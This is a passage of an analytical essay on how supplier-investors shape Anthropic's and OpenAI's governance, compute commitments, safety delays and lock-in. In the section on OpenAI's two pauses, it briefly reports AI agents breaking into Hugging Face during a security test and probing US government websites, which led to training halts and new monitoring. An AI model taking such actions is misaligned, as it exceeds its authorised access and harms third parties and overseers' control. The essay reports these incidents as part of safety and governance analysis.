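The founders' share protects Anthropic from its suppliers more than the non-voting shares do. If every Class N share gained a vote, Amazon's 14.6% stake would carry about 7.3% of the general vote and Google's 13.4% stake about 6.7%, because all the ordinary shares together have only 49.9%. The founders could still outvote everyone else combined.

Non-voting shares help a supplier avoid antitrust scrutiny. US law generally requires a company to notify the antitrust agencies before buying a large block of voting shares, but not before buying non-voting ones. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's arrangement to Microsoft's 1997 purchase of non-voting Apple shares, which rescued a struggling rival.

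Amazon can't vote its Class N shares, but an unrelated buyer generally could, because the sale would turn them into Class A shares. Amazon could also hurt Anthropic by selling quickly, because its $161 billion stake is large enough to push down the share price.

The limits on the suppliers' stakes are looser than they sound. Amazon's 12% cap only restricts how many of its notes it can convert into shares. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the IPO, so it has a say in whether the cap applies. Google had a firmer limit of 15% before the IPO, according to court documents that Fortune (2026) cited. Even if Amazon converted all its notes, it would gain a larger share of the profits but no general votes.

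### Who can overrule the trust

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders control the general vote that elects the other three. Zinner reports that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Suppliers have no part in the choice. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

The right to fill most of a board's seats may not give control of the board while one of those seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's board on 7 October 2026, six weeks before the IPO. The trust had filled three of its four seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so until the trust filled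 its last seat, its three directors could not win a vote that the other three opposed.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees join them. He thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Employees who are not founders get Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters. This structure leaves Anthropic's founders, trustees and employees to settle disputes among themselves and prevents Amazon or Google from outvoting them, but the founders could still decide to put a supplier's wishes first.

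Suppliers that own stock in a lab may be able to sue its directors even if their shares carry no votes. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to balance profit with other interests. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders in a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce that duty if they own at least $2 million of its stock. A supplier could argue that the directors had neglected its financial interests, though courts give directors a lot of room to strike the balance.

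### The conflicts that remain in the contracts

This structure doesn't change what Anthropic owes its suppliers. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could prevent Anthropic from getting enough capacity.

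Anthropic's independence is most at risk if it defaults. Some missed payments or breaches of other terms could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and limit its use of the $42 billion of notes meant to help it pay. Anthropic would then need Broadcom to waive its rights or agree to new terms, and Broadcom could ask for something in return, which would give it more power over Anthropic than any shareholder vote.

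Broadcom would also have a lot to lose by cutting off Anthropic. The notes could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity, which averages $25 billion a year. Broadcom projects $115 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2027 financial year, when it expects Anthropic to become its largest compute customer.

Cloud providers can also learn about Anthropic's business without a board seat, because they sell its models. Anthropic told investors that these sales give the providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". Amazon and Google could use that information when they price their own competing models.

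### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft's licence

OpenAI relies on a nonprofit to keep control. After the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints and can remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring after OpenAI agreed to conditions, one of which lets a safety committee of the foundation stop the release of a model.

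Microsoft used its right to approve the restructuring to get good terms, including the $250 billion Azure promise. Each month of delay strengthened its bargaining position, because SoftBank, another investor, could cut its promised funding by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

The most unusual limit on Microsoft's power concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide when the company had reached it. Once the board did so, Microsoft would have had no claim on the most powerful models, despite having committed $13 billion. In late 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI, under which OpenAI's systems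 had to be capable of earning about $100 billion in profit.

The limit lost its force in two steps:

- In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include models made after AGI.
- In April 2026 they announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total limit, whatever progress its technology made.

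OpenAI can now sell its products through Amazon and other clouds, which gives it more choice of supplier. But its board can no longer withhold its most advanced models from Microsoft by declaring that OpenAI has reached AGI. That power was always hard to use, because Microsoft, its main supplier, would probably have sued while OpenAI was still running its models on Microsoft's machines. OpenAI has published much less than Anthropic about the rights of its newer supplier-investors, Amazon and Nvidia, so outsiders can't tell whether either has a veto.

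### The November 2023 dispute

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the wishes of Microsoft, the company's main supplier. The board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI. It said Altman had not been consistently candid with directors. It also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The board gave Microsoft no prior notice, according to the CMA, and had no duty to ask for its approval.

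Microsoft had no board seat, but it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and still owed the lab much of the money it had promised. On 20 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

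Nadella said of OpenAI in an interview that day, "We are below them, above them, around them." Microsoft had the chips and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so a research team that moved there could have continued much of its work. Hardly any other employer could have offered both. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

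Other pressures also favored Altman's return. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they stood to lose a lot of money if it fell through. Many were also loyal to Altman. The board explained its decision so poorly that it won little support, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter himself. Other investors wanted Altman back. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, writes that the precise dynamics remain contested, although an independent review found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board.

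Microsoft's offer probably mattered most because it made the employees' threat to resign believable. They could have resigned without it, but they would have needed months to find another company with enough computing capacity for them all. Microsoft's power therefore depended on the staff wanting the same outcome. The episode is strong evidence that a supplier can help defeat a board that has lost its employees' support, but weak evidence that Microsoft could have removed a chief executive whom the staff supported or stopped a decision they agreed with.

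Microsoft got only a non-voting observer seat from the dispute, and gave it up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership. Over the following two years, OpenAI took more and more of its computing business to other providers. If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, it probably would not have let so much of that business go.

A move by hundreds of OpenAI researchers to Microsoft might be harder today, because regulators could treat it as a merger. Microsoft hired most of the staff of another lab, Inflection, in March 2024, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review the hiring as a merger, although it then cleared it.

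Anthropic's trust has not faced such a test in public. If its directors dismissed the chief executive, investors would start selling the company's shares within minutes, and Amazon and Google could both offer jobs and computing to anyone who left. But Anthropic's employees, unlike OpenAI's in 2023, could stay and join the founders in overruling the trust. They would also have a reason to stay, since employees who go to work for a competitor lose their special voting shares, according to Rijo.

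## Safety decisions under heavy purchase commitments

Anthropic's founders can outvote Amazon and Google, but they still have to pay them. A supplier without votes could therefore affect a safety decision simply because its contract makes delay expensive. The argument has four steps:

1. A lab's take-or-pay bills continue while it holds back a model for more testing.
2. The lab was counting on sales of that model to help pay the bills.
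3. Some of its investors' remaining money depends on its revenue, so slow sales can delay that money too.
4. Those investors are also suppliers and earn more as the lab grows, so they have little reason to encourage a slower pace.

A lab with long computing contracts loses more from a safety delay than a lab that rents computers by the month, because the monthly renter can cut its costs while it waits. Labs with long contracts should therefore be less willing to accept delays.

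### What Anthropic owes each month

Anthropic's compute commitments totaled $900.9 billion in its filing of 10 November 2026, up from an earlier $895 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030, an average of $8.9 billion a month over the 51 months from October 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $5.7 billion a month.

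The average overstates the early payments because suppliers are still building much of the capacity and, as Sean points out, Anthropic pays only as they deliver it. The filing has enough detail to separate the first year from the rest.

| Period | Commitments | Average per month | Compared with current monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $5.9bn | 1.0 times |
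| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $9.8bn | 1.7 times |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449bn | $2.5bn | 0.4 times |

The hardest period for Anthropic starts in late 2027. Computing took 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For computing to take the same share from late 2027 until 2030, revenue would have to average about $17 billion a month, three times the current level. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, and three more quarters at that rate would be enough to triple it. But Kahn notes that Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

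Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, one it expected to beat about nine times in ten. He said that with too little computing capacity Anthropic would lose customers to rivals, and with too much it might be unable to pay. The company has since signed far larger contracts, and outsiders can't check whether it still plans so cautiously.

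### What a delay adds to the bill

The rent itself is not a cost of delay, because the lab owes it whether it releases the model or not. The contracts matter because they remove savings that the lab could otherwise make:

*Cost of delay = sales lost − costs avoided*

Suppose a new model would add $2 billion a month to Anthropic's sales, and the company holds it back for three months. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion from them, so serving them cost about 15 cents per dollar of sales. At that rate, serving the new model would take about $0.3 billion of computing a month. The table shows the three-month totals in billions of dollars and assumes that extra research is worth at most what the computers cost.

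| | Monthly rentals | Take-or-pay, computers idle | Take-or-pay, computers moved to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Computing costs avoided | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of extra research | 0 | 0 | Up to 0.9 |
| Cost of the delay | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 to 6.0 |

Take-or-pay contracts make this delay at most 18% more expensive. Most of the cost is lost sales, which any lab would suffer whoever its investors were. The contracts therefore deserve less blame than they get in the popular argument that a lab rushes out a model because its payments are due.

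Take-or-pay contracts discourage a long training pause far more than they discourage a late release. Kahn puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Together with the cost of serving customers, that exceeds Zinner's estimate of the whole computing bill, so the figure may include other expenses. On either estimate, research took roughly three-quarters of the computing. At the coming year's average of $5.9 billion a month, three-quarters comes to $4.4 billion. A lab with monthly rentals could save about $13 billion by stopping all research computing for three months, while a lab with take-or-pay contracts would save nothing. The difference would be smaller in practice, because no lab would stop everything and it could give some of the machines to safety research or to customers.

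The money Google can still defer adds little. If a missed revenue target delayed all of Google's remaining $10 billion by a year, and Anthropic borrowed the same sum at the 9% it would pay on Broadcom's notes, the delay would cost $0.9 billion in interest.

Anthropic's cash, about $248 billion after its November share sales, weakens the argument further, because a safety delay of a few months would not threaten the company's survival. If sales stopped growing and costs other than computing stayed at their third-quarter level (about $5.6 billion a quarter, excluding a large non-cash donation charge), Anthropic could pay all its bills for about four years. If sales halved at once and those other costs did not fall, it could do so for nearly three years.

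OpenAI is probably more exposed. Its three largest known cloud contracts, with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, total about $688 billion, nearly fourteen times its annual revenue. In November it was still struggling to fill a funding round. It has not published when the contract payments are due or how much cash it has.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 despite these commitments. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. On 18 August, the company said it had halted reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Fortune (2026) described a new rule that staff must stop a training run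 or test at once if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an automated alert is false.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause as it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers the safeguards the company now uses.

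There is no public evidence that a supplier tried to prevent or shorten either pause. The pauses show that heavy commitments don't make pausing impossible, but they are a mild test of the argument because both were short and OpenAI kept selling the models it had already released. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. Nine days before the second pause, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity. Any training machines it could switch to serving customers would have earned money during the pause. A six-month pause during a glut of computing capacity would be a much harder test.

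OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company said it would not charge customers for the monitoring. Its suppliers have no reason to object, because the monitoring increases the amount of computing OpenAI rents from them. A supplier's interests conflict with safety work mainly when that work would lead a lab to use fewer computers or grow more slowly.

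OpenAI has publicly cited its rivals as the reason it won't slow down alone. Siddiqui reported that, at a staff meeting, Altman discussed a voluntary pause taken jointly with other labs. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

### Anthropic's held-back models and its dropped pledge

Anthropic has held back models both before and after it took suppliers' money. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first version of Claude but delayed its release for more safety testing, *TIME* reported in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later and took the lead in a market that Anthropic might have opened. Amazon and Google had not yet invested in Anthropic, so it had no large cloud contracts to consider.

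In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, but did not put it on general sale. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Withholds New AI Model, Citing Safety Risks* called this decision one of the clearest examples of a lab acting on its safety commitments. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. Anthropic had good security reasons to include companies whose software runs much of the internet, but this also gave several of its suppliers and investors the use of a model that their smaller competitors could not buy.

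The 2026 decision probably cost Anthropic less than it would have in a year with spare computing capacity. Demand for its products exceeded what its computers could serve, so it could fill them with paying work on its existing models. There is no evidence that suppliers pressed it to release Mythos sooner.

Anthropic has weakened the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training potentially dangerous models. The policy, first published in 2023, sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Anthropic intended it as "an internal forcing function" and hoped that other labs would copy it. Under the old version, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that passed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. An Anthropic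 executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The timing partly supports that explanation. Anthropic changed the policy before it signed its largest contracts with Amazon and Broadcom that spring, although it had already promised Microsoft $30 billion. But it may already have been negotiating the larger contracts, and its need for money would have made the old pledge harder to keep either way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about a lab's constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

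### What Anthropic has told shareholders about profit

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can choose less profit. According to its prospectus, its purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Law professor Stavros Gadinis, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), illustrated the effect of this status with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse such a high price even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh that objection against the money.

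The law lets a company make a costly safety decision but doesn't measure whether it does. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". Gadinis pointed out that the trust can't make the company's everyday decisions.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic does not fully maximise its profits. But he also thought the company was playing down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. In his reading, the business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

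The plan itself could therefore conflict with the safety policy. On 2 November Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reported, and eight days later it said it had. The IPO still succeeded the following week, so the disclosure did not frighten investors away. Later decisions will be harder than the one in 2022, because public shareholders will see the cost of any delay in the share price.

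### The GPT-4 test in India

The clearest case of a supplier ignoring a lab's safety process comes from Microsoft. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without waiting for approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft panel that reviewed new models. Microsoft first denied the account and later confirmed it.

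OpenAI's management did not tell the directors about the test, according to Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. After a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned it, an employee stopped one of the directors in a hallway and asked whether they knew.

Microsoft's investment had bought it a licence to OpenAI's technology, and it hosted the models on its own cloud, so it could offer GPT-4 to users without asking. OpenAI was also weeks away from its largest investment yet from Microsoft, in January 2023. This gave OpenAI's managers a reason not to object to the test, though no published evidence shows that it influenced them.

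The case fits the cost-of-delay argument badly, because OpenAI did not rush out a model to meet its purchase commitments. To improve its own product, Microsoft bypassed the review of a safety board that its partnership with OpenAI had created. A lab can keep full control of its own releases and still lose control of a model that a supplier has the right to use.

### Export controls and Nvidia's investment

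A supplier-investor could also try to influence what a lab argues for in public. Anthropic has long supported US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which cost Nvidia sales. In spring 2025, Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in a fake pregnancy belly and packing them with live lobsters, and Nvidia publicly dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". That June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

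Anthropic continued to speak out after Nvidia agreed to invest in it in November 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia still bought more Anthropic shares the following November.

Anthropic's support for export controls is good evidence that Nvidia's money did not silence it on a subject worth billions of dollars to Nvidia. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat Google or Amazon, because it depends on them much more for computing. Nvidia had little power to punish Anthropic, since much of Anthropic's work runs on chips that Google and Amazon design. Export controls also suit Anthropic commercially, because they slow its Chinese competitors and could leave more chips for American buyers. A lab would show its independence more clearly if it criticised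 its main cloud provider over a safety question, against its own commercial interest.

### What medicine and auditing suggest

Medicine has far more data on how funding affects judgement. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They did not score worse on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments.

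Sponsors may have tested better products, but they can also compare them with a weak rival treatment or leave disappointing results unpublished. If something similar happens at AI labs, outsiders should look at which safety tests a lab chose, how long it ran them and what it published, rather than expect to find falsified tests.

US securities rules deal with the same problem in auditing by banning the financial interest. An accounting firm doesn't count as independent if it or anyone working on the audit directly owns even one share of the client. The rule doesn't require proof that the share changed anyone's opinion, because outsiders could rarely prove that in a single case.

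Neither drug research nor auditing is a very good comparison for a supplier's stake in a lab. A drug company pays researchers to test its product, whereas an AI lab tests its own model and would have a conflict of interest even without supplier investment. Outside testers whom the labs pay are closer to the medical example. An auditor, unlike a supplier, is hired to reassure outsiders, and a company can replace its auditor fairly easily. A lab needs very large sums of money, so a ban on supplier ownership would hurt it much more than the ban on auditors owning shares in their clients hurts those clients.

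Like a company's auditors, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But the founders and employees who make most day-to-day safety decisions own shares, and would lose money from a delay whether or not Amazon and Google were investors.

### Separating suppliers from ordinary commercial pressure

Labs that are not funded by their suppliers also cut corners. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google had overruled an internal warning that its Bard chatbot was not ready, as it hurried to compete with ChatGPT. Google was spending its own profits on its own computers, so competition alone was enough to produce the kind of decision that critics blame on suppliers' money.

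Suppliers also stand to lose a great deal if a lab causes a disaster. Anthropic has warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported. A rough calculation shows how Amazon might see the three-month delay in the earlier example:

- The delay costs Anthropic $6 billion, about 0.55% of its $1.1 trillion market value. An ordinary shareholder gains from waiting if the delay cuts the chance of an accident that destroys the company by more than 0.55 percentage points.
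- Amazon loses 14.6% of the $6 billion, or $0.9 billion, through its shares. An accident could cost it its $161 billion stake and about $33 billion of profit on Anthropic's contract, if it makes 30 cents on each dollar. Amazon gains from waiting if the delay cuts the risk by more than about 0.45 points.

Amazon should therefore be slightly more patient than an ordinary shareholder, because the take-or-pay contract protects its rental income during a delay but not after a collapse. People who argue that suppliers push labs to hurry overlook this. The result changes if a delay leads the lab to order less computing in its next contract, because the supplier would lose the profit on those orders. A supplier that owns parts of several labs might also get its money back from a rival lab. If investors took the delay as a sign of trouble and Anthropic's shares fell by 5%, both thresholds would be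 much higher, at 5 points for the ordinary shareholder and about 4 for Amazon. None of these figures includes the harm an accident would do to people outside the companies, which no investor has to bear in full.

Better evidence would have to come from situations in which suppliers and other investors want different things. A lab's releases might cluster just before a supplier's funding target, as Winstar's orders did at the end of Lucent's quarters. Outsiders can't check this for Google's remaining payments, because the revenue targets are secret. Suppliers could also show their priorities by agreeing, or refusing, to postpone minimum payments during a safety pause. A pension fund that owned shares in the lab might welcome the postponement, while the supplier would lose income.

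There are too few labs, and they differ in too many other ways, for a statistical comparison to settle the question. Private messages would be better evidence. The FTC staff's documents end in September 2024, before most of the largest contracts and all of the 2026 pauses. An investigator with the same legal powers could ask for everything that Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Nvidia wrote to OpenAI between 20 September and 1 October 2026, while OpenAI's training runs were paused.

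## Dependence on one supplier's chips and cloud

A lab that objects to how a supplier treats it can credibly threaten to leave only if it can afford to. Leaving is expensive if the lab has written its software for one company's chips, has promised payments in advance, receives funding only as the supplier installs capacity, or sells through the supplier's marketplace. Anthropic faces all four constraints with Amazon.

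### Software written for one kind of chip

Engineers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has developed since 2006 and that works only on its own hardware. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different tools. Most researchers write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which can translate the same code for several kinds of chip, so moving a small model to another kind of chip may take little work. But a leading lab spreads a model over many thousands of chips, and its engineers write the most heavily used routines by hand and plan how the chips pass data to one another. To switch chips, they have to redo much of this work and check that the model's answers are as good as before.

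Checking that a model works properly on a particular chip can be hard, as Anthropic found in 2025. Some users got worse answers from Claude that August and September, and the company traced part of the problem to its servers running Google's TPU chips. A faulty setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A separate fault in the program that translates code for TPUs could make the model skip the most likely next word. Anthropic had used TPUs for years, so a lab new to them should expect worse problems.

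### Payments and promises of exclusivity

Take-or-pay minimums, such as the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes three cloud providers, discourage labs from switching because a lab that left would pay for two sets of machines and use only one. Exclusivity clauses are stricter. Until January 2025, Microsoft had the sole right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity, so OpenAI could not buy elsewhere without Microsoft's agreement.

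The Ohio campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions, in return for Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's rent. OpenAI plans to use up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, but it generally can't put them at this campus, whose first stage has room for 4.25 gigawatts.

The leases last 20 years. If OpenAI replaced its chips every five years, the clause could cover four generations, each worth $150 billion to $200 billion to Nvidia by Nvidia's estimate. AMD could offer a better, cheaper chip in 2033 and still not win the space. OpenAI would also have less leverage in price talks with Nvidia, because it would owe rent even on an empty building. How tightly the clause binds OpenAI depends on the exceptions and on whether the clause outlasts the guarantee, which can end early if OpenAI gets a good credit rating.

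### Funding that depends on installed capacity

Amazon's remaining $15 billion for Anthropic becomes available in steps as the two companies reach capacity milestones. Anthropic could delay that money by buying TPUs instead of some of the capacity. AMD's warrants have a similar effect on OpenAI, which earns AMD shares only as it takes delivery of AMD chips.

This kind of lock-in weakens as a lab finds other sources of money. Amazon's $15 billion equals about 6% of the cash Anthropic held after its November share sales, so the risk of losing it would have little influence on which chips Anthropic chooses. OpenAI has more at stake, because $35 billion of the money Amazon promised it is conditional and it has had more trouble finding other investors.

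### Sales through the supplier's marketplace

Cloud companies also sell the labs' models. A business that already uses Amazon's cloud can add Claude to its existing bill and often avoid approving a new vendor. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026, as EconoTimes reported. Reuters obtained an earlier draft of the prospectus, and 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of its report, gives the details for 2025:

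- Amazon and Google's platforms carried $2.16 billion of sales, or 47% of revenue, up from 32% in 2024.
- Anthropic paid them about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales.
- The two companies were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of the year.

If the 48% share and the 16-cent fee still applied in the third quarter of 2026, the platforms would have earned about $1.3 billion that quarter from selling Claude, in addition to what Anthropic paid them for computing.

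If Anthropic left Amazon's data centres, Claude would not automatically leave Amazon's marketplace. But Amazon decides which models its salespeople recommend, and it has its own Nova models to sell. Anthropic warned in the draft that cloud providers' knowledge of its prices could affect how much computing they give it and how hard they promote its products. The draft also describes selling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as an advantage that no single company could easily copy, and both descriptions are fair. Customers can get Claude on three rival clouds, so no single provider controls all these sales, and a provider that dropped Claude would lose the fees it earns from Claude and might lose customers too.

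### When switching pays

A lab should switch suppliers only if:

*saving > cost of moving software + payments still owed + cost of replacing lost funding*

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year with its supplier, and a rival offers equivalent computing for $7 billion a year. Switching would save $12 billion over four years, but the lab would spend $3 billion on rewriting software and running both systems during the move. It would still owe its old supplier at least $8 billion for the last year of their contract. It would also lose a $10 billion investment the supplier had promised, and raising that money elsewhere would cost an extra $2 billion. The table adds these costs one at a time, in billions of dollars.

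| | Software only | Software and minimum payment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving over four years | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Moving the software | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Payments still owed | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Replacing the funding | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gain from switching | 9 | 1 | -1 |

Together, the three costs keep the lab with a supplier that charges 43% more than its rival. The rival would have to cut its price below $6.75 billion a year to win the business. If the current supplier also sold the lab's models through its marketplace, any profit the lab lost on those sales would add to the cost of leaving.

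Losing the promised $10 billion would cost the lab only what it takes to replace the money, because the lab would have given the supplier shares in return and would have to offer new investors something too. That cost is almost nothing if many other investors are willing, but if no one else will fund the lab, as was the case for Winstar with Lucent, it could lose the whole company.

The result changes if the invented lab waits until its contract ends to switch. It then saves only $9 billion over the remaining three years but owes its old supplier nothing, for a net gain of $4 billion. Waiting helps much less with a long contract, such as Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, which lasts until April 2036.

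Growth helps more. If the lab's needs doubled, it could leave its existing $10 billion of work where it was and give the new $10 billion to the rival. It would save the same $12 billion compared with buying everything from the old supplier, and it would owe no minimum payment for unused machines. Even if it lost the promised funding, it would gain $7 billion. A lab can add suppliers without breaking a contract while it is growing, but if its needs shrink, it has to choose which idle machines to pay for.

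### How far the labs have spread their business

Both leading labs have added suppliers while growing fast. Anthropic can run its models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and is adding AMD's. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that assigns each job to a suitable chip and cloud, which took Anthropic "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic has already paid most of that cost, so it can move another job to a different chip or cloud fairly cheaply, while a lab that has written everything for Nvidia's CUDA would still have to pay it.

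Anthropic is also trying to depend less on the clouds through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and places them in data centres that partners run for it. It secures the building space early and orders chips later, when it knows better what it needs, which gives it a freer choice of chip. But the largest lease so far, worth $125.2 billion over five years, is for chips that come through Broadcom. For those chips, Anthropic depends on Broadcom instead of a cloud provider, and Broadcom may also become its lender.

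OpenAI gained the formal right to buy computing elsewhere in January 2025. Microsoft still received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue that year, and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of accounts that reached the press. Some of that money may be Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than rent for computing. OpenAI's future commitments are much less concentrated. Of the roughly $688 billion in its three largest known cloud contracts, Oracle has 44%, Microsoft 36% and Amazon 20%. The change took years because a lab cannot move into new data centres until they are built.

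### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

A contract that can be ended at short notice might seem the best protection against lock-in. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing from SpaceX, whose AI business develops the rival Grok models. The companies have since expanded the deal, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the old and new terms.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
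|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25bn | About $3.1bn |
| Maximum total | About $46bn | $120.5bn |
| Earliest notice to leave | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic could thus leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May, but SpaceX can leave on the same dates. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce, The Next Web reported. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at one of the two sites it rents to Anthropic, according to the filing text that Willison (2026) highlighted. Since SpaceX wanted the exit clause, the clause is little evidence of Anthropic's bargaining power.

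The $3.1 billion a month is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in an average month of the third quarter of 2026, so replacing that capacity at 90 days' notice would be very hard. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX can give notice months before much of Anthropic's longer-term capacity is due, and that some of that capacity may never arrive. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building.

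SpaceX would also lose a great deal. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5.0 billion. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily rent the machines to others. That is probably true while computing is scarce, but much less certain in a slump.

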